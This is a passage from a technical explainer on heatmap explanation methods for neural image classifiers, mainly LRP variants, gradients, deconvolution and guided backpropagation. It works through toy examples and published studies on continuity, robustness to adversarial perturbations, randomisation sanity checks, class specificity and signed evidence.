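LRP-α2β1, the rule behind the curves that Samek and colleagues label "LRP", has no jump at the line $x_1 = x_2$, but it jumps elsewhere. At (1, 0.001), the only negative contribution to $h_1$ is a tiny one from $x_2$. The rule gives negative contributions −1 times the neuron's relevance however small they are, so $x_2$ receives about −0.5 from this neuron, and the heatmap is (1.499, −0.499). At (1, 0), the negative contribution is zero. If the implementer then divides the relevance among the positive contributions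 alone, which keeps the total right, the heatmap is (1, 0). A change of 0.001 in one input has moved the scores by a total of 0.998. Montavon and colleagues mention that one can add small stabilising terms to the denominators, but that turns the jump into a steep slope, as it does in LRP-ε.

LRP-α1β0 can also violate continuity when a neuron has a positive bias. Consider a neuron that computes $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, with the bias left out of LRP's denominator. At (0.001, 0), the first input makes the only contribution and receives the whole output, 1.001. At (0, 0.001), the second input receives it. This jump can't happen with a zero or negative bias, because the neuron's output never exceeds the sum of its positive contributions and so shrinks to zero as they do. Montavon and colleagues assume such biases when they derive the rule, and they advise practitioners to enforce them during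 training. Samek and colleagues used other researchers' trained classifiers unchanged, so the biases may not have met this condition.

Max-pooling is a third source of jumps, and here the choice of rule makes no difference. If a pooling layer rather than a ReLU network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the winner-take-all treatment gives (1.01, 0) and then (0, 1.01), as the gradient does. The proportional rule that Montavon and colleagues recommend instead would give (0.508, 0.502), with a ratio of 0.7. However, this rule also assigns relevance to neurons below the maximum. At (1, 0.5), the smaller number receives a third of the relevance, although setting it to zero would leave the output unchanged.

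Both classifiers in the 2017 comparison share one architecture with three max-pooling layers, and all three methods sent the signal to the largest input in each pool. Strictly, none of the methods was continuous in Samek and colleagues' setting. In a network with thousands of neurons, a single change in which input is largest may move very little relevance, so the size of the jumps matters more than whether any exist. The paper does not report how large they are.

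One can also write the same maximum as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. At the input (2, 1), LRP-α1β0 gives (1.5, 0.5) for the tutorial's network, (1, 1) for the first of these formulas and (2, 0) for the second. All three heatmaps are continuous and add up to 2, but they differ in how much they attribute to the smaller number. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that a similar counterexample, with two networks that differ only in how they arrange their ReLUs, first exposed this dependence of LRP on the implementation. LRP-0 avoids the dependence in a network without biases, because there it equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function. So in this example, LRP-0 gives scores that don't depend on the implementation and LRP-α1β0 gives continuous scores, but neither rule does both.

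### A 2 that slides across the image

Montavon and colleagues also tested continuity on a real classifier, a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. They moved a 2 from left to right, computed a heatmap at every position, and summed the scores in each quadrant of the image. The network's output for the class "2" varied rather little, but the quadrant totals for sensitivity analysis and gradient × input varied strongly. Deep Taylor LRP, which applies LRP-α1β0 in the hidden layers and a special rule to the pixels, produced totals that they describe as reasonably continuous.

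The experiment supports the ranking from the toy function, though it uses a single digit in a single network, and the paper reports curves rather than values of its measure. Shifting the digit by one pixel also turns many black pixels white and many white ones black, so the distance between the two images is too large to count as a small change in the formula, and a good heatmap should move with the digit. Adding up the scores by quadrant allows for this movement but also hides any jumps between pixels in the same quadrant.

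### Attacks that change the heatmap and not the prediction

Changing the input from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) reverses the gradient heatmap, even though the change is too small to notice and the output stays at exactly 1.01. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for such attacks on photographs from two standard collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They limited how much any pixel could change, required the predicted label to stay the same, and looked for the perturbation that most damaged the heatmap, for example by lowering the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. They succeeded against gradient heatmaps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, cite this vulnerability as one reason to want heatmaps that respond little to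 small changes.

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, showed how to replace a heatmap with a chosen one rather than only damage it. They picked a target heatmap, such as that of an unrelated image, and adjusted the input's pixels to minimise the sum of two penalties: the distance between the current heatmap and the target, and the change in the network's output. The resulting images looked almost the same as the originals to a person and kept nearly the same output, but their heatmaps resembled the target. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the surface formed by inputs with the same output. If this surface bends sharply, moving along it can greatly change the gradient's direction without changing the output.

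LRP was among the methods they manipulated, and above the first layer they used the positive-contributions rule, the one that behaves best on $\max(x_1, x_2)$. That may seem to contradict the table, but continuity only rules out infinite steepness. Suppose the output of a network is

$$f(x) = h_3 + 100\,h_1 + 100\,h_2 ,$$

with the same three hidden neurons as before. At (1.01, 1), LRP-α1β0 gives (2.01, 1), and at (1, 1.01) it gives (1, 2.01). The output is 3.01 both times. The ratio is 143, as bad as that of gradient × input in the earlier example, although this heatmap has no jump anywhere. Large weights alone are enough to make a continuous method attackable.

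Scoring each pixel by removing it guards against jumps more directly, because the score is the difference between two outputs, $f(x)$ and $f$ without the pixel, and can't jump if $f$ doesn't. On $\max(x_1, x_2)$, removing the larger number at (1.01, 1) lowers the output by 0.01 and removing the smaller one changes nothing, which gives (0.01, 0) and a ratio of 1.4. *On the robustness of removal-based feature attributions* derives upper bounds of this kind for a whole class of such methods, both for changes to the input and for changes to the model. It also notes that earlier research on robustness had concentrated on gradients. A weakness of removal is that both scores in the example are close to zero, since either number can stand in for the other, so they give little information about where 1.01 came from.

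### Max-sensitivity and the perfect constant heatmap

For a ReLU network, the ratio in the tutorial's measure is often infinite for gradient heatmaps, and an infinite value can't rank one such method above another. Yeh and colleagues therefore leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap within a fixed distance $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(R, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|R(y) - R(x)\| .$$

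This is finite as long as the scores are bounded. For the maximum of two numbers at (1.01, 1) with $r = 0.02$, it is 1.41 for squared gradients and 0.023 for LRP-α1β0. Yeh and colleagues estimate it by trying random nearby inputs. The estimate can be too low, because a random search can miss the direction an attacker would find.

A heatmap that assigns every pixel the same fixed number for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero, which is the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues point this out themselves and conclude that sensitivity is only a partial measure. They pair it with infidelity, which tests whether the heatmap predicts the effect of substantial changes. If $I$ is a random perturbation, infidelity is the average of

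$$\left( \sum_i I_i R_i - \bigl( f(x) - f(x - I) \bigr) \right)^2 .$$

A blank heatmap predicts that no perturbation changes anything, and it pays for this here.

Yeh and colleagues prove that if a heatmap is much more sensitive than the function it explains, its infidelity must be large at some nearby input. The maximum of two numbers shows why. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 reduces the output by 0.01 at (1.01, 1) and doesn't change it at (1, 1.01). The two effects are almost equal, as they must be for a continuous function. But the gradient predicts a drop of 0.5 at the first input and none at the second, so at least one of its predictions must be badly wrong. This is a better argument for continuity than wanting heatmaps to look steady, but it works only if the heatmap is supposed to explain changes larger than 0.01, because the gradient predicts the effect of smaller ones exactly.

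### Averaging as a repair

A simple way to smooth out a jump is to average the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of an image. SmoothGrad, the best-known version, adds random noise to every pixel. For LRP, Montavon and colleagues suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in every direction, then shifting each heatmap back before averaging. They recommend this method for heatmaps spoiled by noisy filters in the first layer or by filters that move across the image in large steps.

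Suppose we take the maximum of two numbers after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. At (1.01, 1) the first number remains the larger in 53% of the noisy copies, so the averaged squared gradient is (0.53, 0.47), and at (1, 1.01) it is (0.47, 0.53). The ratio falls from 141 to 8 and stays there however close the two points are. In this example the limit is about 0.8 divided by the standard deviation, so doubling the noise halves it. However, the averaged heatmap describes a neighbourhood, and with strong noise it will be close to (0.5, 0.5) even where one number is clearly larger.

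Yeh and colleagues prove that an averaged heatmap's max-sensitivity is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original heatmaps over the neighbourhood. Averaging also lowers infidelity under further conditions, roughly when the heatmap fluctuates much more than the function and the errors in nearby heatmaps have different signs and cancel. Their experiments mostly support these results. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, for gradients multiplied by the input, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15, although they state that smoothing improved both measures for every method and data set.

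All this assumes enough copies. With 50 copies in the example above, the first score is the fraction of copies in which $x_1$ was the larger number, and it typically differs from the true average by 0.07. That error is larger than the true average's distance from one half, which is 0.03, so two runs on the same input could rank the numbers in opposite orders.

How many copies LRP needs is the subject of Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, which they presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026. They start from a general inequality for averages. If every score lies in a range of width $w$, then with probability $1 - p$ the average over $m$ copies misses its long-run value by at most

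$$w \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2m}} .$$

The error shrinks with the square root of $m$ for every method, so the methods differ in $w$. For gradients, the bound on $w$ is a product of the weights' sizes in all layers. If the backward pass starts with 1 instead of $f(x)$, the bound for LRP-α1β0 is 1 for any weights and depth, because the scores are then shares of a whole. For LRP-α2β1 in a network of $n$ layers, Binder and colleagues obtain a bound of $3 \cdot 4^{\,n-1}$, which exceeds 780,000 for ten layers.

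These are worst cases, and even the best of them guarantees little about a single pixel. With $w = 1$, about 185 copies guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. But the average score in an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 0.00002, so an error of 0.1 would be about 5,000 times the average score. The theorem is more useful for comparing rules than for choosing a number of copies.

Binder and colleagues checked the comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each photograph, they computed two independent averages of 25, 50 or 100 heatmaps and measured the distance between them. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with added noise and 25 copies per average, the distance for squared gradients was 447 times as large as for LRP-α1β0 and 69 times as large as for LRP-α2β1. Most of this difference comes from the scale of the scores. After they rescaled the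 averages to equal length, the factors fell to 2.2 and 1.0.

The remaining advantage also depends on the rule and the network. Binder and colleagues tried LRP-γ, which gives positive contributions extra weight and approaches LRP-α1β0 as its parameter γ grows. On Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer network, the rescaled averages of LRP-γ were further apart than those of squared gradients in every setting. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* adds that heatmaps become less faithful if β is too high or γ too low, as measured by a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first. None of these results measures continuity, because an average can converge quickly and still produce very different heatmaps for two similar images.

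### When a heatmap ought to jump

A more stable heatmap isn't always more accurate. In their ImageNet experiments, Yeh and colleagues built one heatmap specifically to predict what happens when square patches are removed from the image. Among the methods they compared on sensitivity, it had by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04 against 0.25 for plain gradients multiplied by the input, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. They raise the objection that a heatmap may be sensitive because the model is, in which case smoothing would hide something true about the model.

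Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) that no attribution method can both provide recourse and be continuous for every model. An explanation provides recourse if a person can use it to change a decision, as when a rejected applicant learns what to improve. They require the scores to point in a direction in which a feasible change achieves the desired result, whenever such a change exists.

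One input is enough to see why. Suppose a school admits applicants whose profile $x$ is at least 1 (clearly scientific) or at most −1 (clearly artistic), and an applicant can change $x$ by at most 1.2. Someone at 0.5 can reach 1 but not −1, so the explanation must give a positive score. Someone at −0.5 must get a negative one. Everyone in between can reach at least one of the thresholds, so a score of zero, which gives no direction for changing $x$, is never allowed. A continuous score must pass through zero somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so it can't meet these requirements.

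The jump in this example is harmless if it occurs at $x = 0$, where both directions work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning several directions instead of one. An applicant in the middle would then learn about both options, much as LRP-α1β0 assigns relevance to both numbers when they are nearly equal.

The theorem concerns explanations that tell people what to change, so it limits local heatmaps more than global ones. A global heatmap that divides up the current score of a scooter photograph doesn't have to show how to improve the photograph, so the proof doesn't prevent it from being continuous. In sensitivity analysis, by contrast, the heatmap comes from the gradient. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the effect of a small change switches from one number to the other at the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the gradient fails the continuity criterion because it correctly shows a jump in the function's slope.

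## Image specificity and the rotated digits

A heatmap that is the same for every image satisfies the continuity criterion perfectly but fails the image-specificity criterion, as does any picture that shows only what is typical of the class. In their preprint, Samek and colleagues give the example of a partly hidden bicycle. Wheels and handlebars distinguish bicycles from other classes on average, but they can't explain the classifier's answer for a photograph where they are hidden. The answer may still be correct, because other parts of the bicycle or the presence of a cyclist can be enough.

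### The rotated digits

Samek and colleagues demonstrate image specificity on a network without pooling layers that they trained on handwritten digits. They compute a new heatmap after each slight rotation of a 3. The LRP heatmap turns with the digit, but the deconvolution heatmap stays the same.

The reason becomes clear if we write out the whole backward pass of deconvolution. Let $W_l$ contain the weights leading into hidden layer $l$, let $w_k$ contain the output weights for class $k$, and let $[\cdot]_+$ set negative values to zero. With $L$ hidden layers, the signal that reaches the pixels is

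$$R_0 = W_1^\top \big[ W_2^\top \big[ \cdots \big[ w_k\, f(x) \big]_+ \cdots \big]_+ \big]_+ = f(x)\; W_1^\top \big[ W_2^\top \big[ \cdots \big[ w_k \big]_+ \cdots \big]_+ \big]_+ .$$

The second step holds for a positive score, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The expression after $f(x)$ contains no activations, so the image affects only the overall strength of the heatmap. Even this difference disappears if the software rescales each heatmap before colouring it. A negative score reverses the starting signal and produces a second fixed pattern, so each class has at most two patterns.

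A network with two pixels shows the effect in numbers:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_2 - x_1), \qquad f(x) = h_1 + h_2 .$$

One image has a stroke in the left pixel, (1, 0), and the other has it in the right pixel, (0, 1). Both images have a score of 2. Only $h_1$ is active for the first image and only $h_2$ for the second.

| Method | Stroke on the left | Stroke on the right |
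|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| LRP-0, LRP-α1β0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

Deconvolution sends a signal of 2 through both hidden neurons, although one is inactive, and each pixel gets 2·2 − 2 = 2. LRP follows the stroke because its filtering rule multiplies each weight by the activation below it, so an empty pixel receives nothing.

Samek and colleagues accept that pooling switches would make deconvolution depend on the image, but they still want the filtering layers to use the activations. They think a neuron that responds strongly to an image should pass back a larger share.

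### Whether gradients fail as well

The table also gives a counterexample to the journal version's remark that "both the methods" lack image specificity without pooling layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a ReLU network as a product of matrices, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla f(x) = W_1^\top M_1\, W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_L^\top M_L\, w_k .$$

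The image affects the heatmap through the masks $M_l$, which have a 1 for every active neuron in layer $l$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Simonyan and colleagues had already described their gradient maps as specific to a given image and class.

The remark in the journal is still partly right, because the gradient changes only when a neuron switches on or off. In the two-pixel network, the images (1, 0) and (1, 0.4) activate the same neuron and have the same derivatives, 2 and −1, while the LRP-0 heatmap changes from (2, 0) to (2, −0.4). A classifier without hidden layers has no neurons to switch, so its gradient is the same for all images. In a digit network with many hidden neurons, a rotation will probably switch some of them. Samek and colleagues compare only LRP and deconvolution on the rotated digits, so it is not known how much this changes the gradient heatmap.

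### Dependence on the class and the weights

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, would follow the rotated digits as well as LRP does, but it can't explain a classification because it involves no classifier. The rotated digits also don't test whether a heatmap depends on the class and the trained weights, as it should. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" should differ from the one for "dog", and replacing the trained weights with random numbers should change the heatmap.

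Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested how much a heatmap depends on the neuron it is supposed to explain. They ran an image through AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and kept the pooling switches and ReLU masks from the forward pass. They started the backward pass from the most active neuron, from another neuron picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all neurons. The heatmaps barely differed for deconvolution, the gradient or a hybrid of the two, especially when the backward pass started close to the output. The gradient and the hybrid highlighted the main object in an image, but choosing a different class neuron did not make them highlight a different object.

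Pooling makes deconvolution specific to the image but not to the class. The result for gradients is less conclusive because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures by eye. Sixt and colleagues later measured how similar the heatmap for the correct class is to the heatmap for a random class. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Gradient-based methods scored between about 0.4 and 0.8, so their heatmaps change with the class.

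### Guided backpropagation

The hybrid that Mahendran and Vedaldi tested closely resembles guided backpropagation, a popular method with unusually sharp heatmaps. It computes a gradient but, as Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, explains, applies an additional ReLU to the backward signal wherever the network has a ReLU. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as a combination of the gradient and deconvolution, because it removes a signal if either method would:

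$$R_j \cdot \mathbf{1}(z_j > 0) \cdot \mathbf{1}(R_j > 0) .$$

In the three-pixel network from the introduction, the gradient is (4, −1, −1). Guided backpropagation gives (4, −2, 0) because the backward ReLU removes the negative signal for filter G.

The sharp outlines come mostly from this backward ReLU. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight combinations of backward rules and recovered the edges of objects only when they used it. The pooling switches mattered less than they expected. When they ignored the switches and sent each signal to the centre of its pooling region, the hybrid still produced a recognisable picture.

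Nie, Zhang and Patel explain this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018). They analyse a three-layer network with random weights, extend the analysis to more realistic networks, and conclude that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image.

In a simplified version of the argument, a layer has many random filters that point in all directions equally often. The forward mask keeps the filters that point within 90 degrees of the image patch below them. Because the backward ReLU has removed all negative signals, the method adds these filters with positive weights. If the signals are similar in size, the parts of the filters perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the sum points in the direction of the patch. The method returns an approximate copy of the patch regardless of the class it started from.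 Since each filter in a convolutional network covers only a small area, this happens patch by patch and yields a sharp picture.

With the plain gradient, the signals are both positive and negative, so the active filters largely cancel out and leave something like noise. Deconvolution has no forward mask, so its filters point in all directions and cancel out too. Deconvolution needs max-pooling to recover the image, because the switches send each filter back to the position where the patch matched it best.

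### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on a network's weights. They replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also ran a version in which they randomised only one layer at a time. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained networks. The networks included Inception v3 (a deep ImageNet classifier) and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

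The gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps appeared not to change, however many layers were random. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. Their corrected experiments still show no visible change when only the last layer is random. Since the last layer computes the class scores, a heatmap that doesn't depend on it can't explain why one class scored higher than another.

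Gradient × input gave a mixed result. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar to the original, but with the signs included, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the input. If the background pixels are zero, multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, so the digit or bird stands out even in a random network. LRP-0 has the same weakness wherever it equals gradient × input. This also weakens the evidence from the rotated digits, because a heatmap multiplied by the pixel values will change with the digit even if the network has learned nothing. Samek and colleagues refer to the 2015 LRP paper for details of their digit network, and that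 paper's network codes the background as −1 instead of 0. With that coding, the digit would show in the signs of the scores rather than in their size.

### Why some LRP rules ignore the class

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to LRP and found that its most common rules fail. Their explanation starts with LRP-α1β0, the rule that behaved best on continuity. At each layer, this rule multiplies the relevance from the layer above by a matrix of non-negative shares. The heatmap is therefore the product of many non-negative matrices and a starting vector that specifies the class. Alber notes that deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, two methods with different motivations, use the same rule in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, so the problem affects them too.

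Repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices makes different starting vectors more and more alike. Suppose every layer uses the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the two classes start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dividing the matrix by 3 would turn its entries into shares, but this doesn't affect the direction of the results. The cosine in the last column is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way.

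| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 | 0.997 |

After three layers, the first class has 14/27 of its relevance on the first pixel, and the second class has 13/27 there. Each further layer divides the difference between these shares by 3. In the limit, the product of the matrices has the form $c\gamma^\top$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Applying it to any starting vector $v$ gives

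$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c .$$

The starting vector now determines only the number in brackets, which scales the heatmap and may reverse its sign. The pattern $c$ is the same for every class.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices behaves this way if the matrices approach a limit whose columns are neither zero nor at right angles to each other. A real network has a finite number of layers with different weights, so the theorem alone doesn't show how similar its heatmaps will be. To measure this, they replaced the relevance at a high layer of a trained network with two random vectors, passed both down by the rule under test, and computed the cosine between the results. They did this for 200 images in each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

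LRP-α1β0 converged fastest. Even in the six-layer network, its median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999. On VGG-16, it produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

LRP-α2β1 also reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although its matrices contain negative entries. Samek and colleagues ran this rule on classifiers with only eight layers with weights, so the convergence may have been weaker there than in VGG-16 or ResNet-50. Giving still more weight to negative contributions, with α = 5 and β = −4, reduced the convergence on VGG-16 but produced noisy heatmaps.

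LRP-0 did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference image. Both let negative quantities mix with positive ones, which can undo the blending. In the example, following $A$ with a matrix that has negative entries gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

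and the two classes are at right angles again. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance no longer influenced each other, it converged too.

Other researchers had already noticed that some LRP heatmaps barely depend on the class. One remedy, contrastive LRP, takes the heatmap for the target class and subtracts a heatmap for all other classes. In the example, this would leave (1, −1) after three layers, which distinguishes the classes. But the difference is small compared with the 27 units in each heatmap, and it gets relatively smaller with every layer. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction makes the heatmaps more sensitive to the class but doesn't stop the convergence.

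Composite rules, here LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule below, are a better but incomplete remedy. On VGG-16, composite heatmaps did change when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights. The upper layers could affect how much relevance went to each region, but the fine detail within a region stayed much the same because convergence began as soon as the αβ rule was applied. On ResNet-50, the composite rule did not prevent convergence across the whole image. This network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few small filters are enough to mix relevance from every part of the image.

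### Objections to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend methods that do badly on these tests. All five researchers behind the 2017 comparison contributed to this reply. The reply starts from the finding that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules change less than gradients under randomisation, but do clearly better when the experimenter blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the network's output falls.

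One part of their explanation concerns SSIM. For two heatmap patches $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the range of the scores. If a method simply outputs new random numbers each time, the covariance is about zero and the factor is small. Such a method would get an excellent result in the randomisation test although it explains nothing. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise itself.

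Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only a network's upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still extract the same features. If those features do not respond to a pixel, no classifier built on them can respond to it either. In their experiment with VGG-16, composite LRP heatmaps gave little relevance to the surface of a lake or to grass both before and after the upper layers were randomised.

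Strongly active features also tend to remain important when weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues proved a bound for two equally large groups of neurons with random weights, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the strong group contributes positively to the next neuron, the weak group contributes more in at most about 3% of cases. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, randomising one late layer hardly changed the LRP heatmap. The scores of the 1,000 classes also remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a completely different heatmap would have misrepresented the network.

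These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only for checking whether randomisation has any effect. They suggest ignoring pixels that the lower layers do not respond to, or leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections are hard to define for networks in general.

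The reply is less convincing as a defence of LRP-α1β0. In the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, the network keeps its trained weights and only the class changes, so the survival of features under randomisation is irrelevant. Heatmaps for two classes that share many features should be somewhat similar, but if the rule returns nearly the same pattern from random starting vectors, the similarity comes from the rule rather than from the shared features.

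Other critics question the choice of images and scores. Binder and colleagues cite work by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the test of Adebayo and colleagues if one compares signed scores instead of absolute ones. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argue that the outcome depends on the data. They built images that contain two objects and trained networks of the same design on different tasks, such as naming the shape or naming the digit. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and the heatmaps looked different from those of a random network.

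On this evidence, guided backpropagation depends on the trained weights when an image contains two competing objects. This doesn't show that the method depends on the class, because Yona and Greenfeld compared differently trained networks, and a network trained to name digits may already ignore shapes in its lower layers. Testing dependence on the class would require explaining two outputs of the same network.

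Researchers continue to use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a transformer image classifier, by randomising the layers from the output downwards. The absolute rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomisation was low, although the Pearson correlation showed more similarity. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. If Binder and colleagues are right, the result supports only the weaker conclusion that HiT's heatmaps depend on its weights.

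## Signed evidence and a 3 explained as a 9

LRP can start its backward pass at any class output, even one the classifier did not choose. Samek and colleagues use this to demonstrate their fourth property, that a heatmap should separate the pixels that support a decision from those that count against it. They compute the heatmap for an image of a 3 as if the network had classified it as a 9. The gap at the upper left of the 3 is blue, as evidence against a 9, because a 9 has a stroke there that closes its upper loop. The gap at the lower left is red, as evidence for a 9, because a 9 has no stroke there either.

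Both gaps are made up of empty pixels, and LRP's usual rules give a pixel no relevance if its value is zero. The demonstration can therefore work only if empty pixels have a nonzero value.

### Scoring a stroke that is missing

A miniature version of the problem needs three pixels: one for the strokes that 3, 8 and 9 have in common, one for the upper-left stroke and one for the lower-left stroke. Ink has the value 1 and an empty pixel has the value −1, as in the digit network of the 2015 LRP paper. A 3 is then (1, −1, −1), a 9 is (1, 1, −1) and an 8 is (1, 1, 1). Let the score for the class 9 be

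$$f_9(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 .$$

A true 9 scores 4 and the 3 scores 2. For the 3, the table compares the methods.

| Method | Shared strokes (ink) | Upper left (empty) | Lower left (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed derivative | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deconvolution | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 2.67 | −2 | 1.33 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

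LRP-0 and LRP-α2β1 reproduce the colours of the demonstration. If we code an empty pixel as 0 and keep ink at 1, the same classifier becomes $4x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_3 - 2$, and the 3 becomes (1, 0, 0). Its score is still 2, but gradient × input gives (4, 0, 0), and LRP-0 gives (2, 0, 0) if we leave the bias out of the denominator. Both gaps disappear from the heatmap. They would also be missing with a deeper network, because an empty pixel coded as 0 contributes nothing to any neuron in the first layer. The blue gap in the demonstration therefore depends partly on how empty pixels are coded.

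### Why a signed derivative is not enough

Sensitivity analysis loses the sign at its last step, when it takes a norm over the three colour channels. Derivatives of 3, −3 and 0 for red, green and blue give a norm of 4.2, and so do −3, 3 and 0. LRP adds up the relevance of the channels instead, so a pixel's total can be negative.

Leaving out the norm and keeping the derivatives' signs would not give the sign of the evidence. In the first row of the table, the derivative is positive at the upper left and negative at the lower left, the reverse of the evidence. It is positive at the upper left because adding ink there would make the image look more like a 9, but the ink is missing, so this pixel counts against a 9. The derivatives would be the same for a true 9, where the upper-left stroke is present and supports the class. Samek and colleagues state more generally that the gradient gives a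 direction in which to change each pixel's colour, but does not directly show whether a region contains evidence for or against the prediction. The sign of the evidence also depends on which side of the reference the pixel lies, and multiplying the derivative by the pixel's value accounts for this.

Deconvolution takes the same norm, but its backward ReLU has already erased negative signals by then, so no change to this last step can restore them. In the three-pixel network from the introduction, leaving out the norm would give the heatmap (16, −8, 0), and the brightest pixel, which lowered the score, would still get zero.

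### Heatmaps without negative scores

LRP-α1β0 fails the criterion of signed evidence. It passes relevance only to positive contributions, so a positive output score yields only positive or zero pixel scores. In the miniature example, the gap at the upper left gets zero, the same as a pixel that the classifier ignores.

Yet the same five researchers had earlier counted the absence of signs in a method's favour, in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015). That paper defines a heatmap as "positive" if none of its scores is below zero, and as "consistent" if its scores also add up to $f(x)$. It uses consistency as a formal test of a heatmap's correctness. Sensitivity analysis passes the test for positivity in the paper's table of methods, whereas the 2017 paper treats its lack of signs as a weakness.

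They assume a function $f(x)$ that measures how much of an object is in the image, with zero meaning none. If $f(x)$ is zero, they want a blank heatmap rather than positive and negative pixel scores that cancel. Positivity, in their words, forces the heatmap "to assume that the model is devoid of contradictory evidence".

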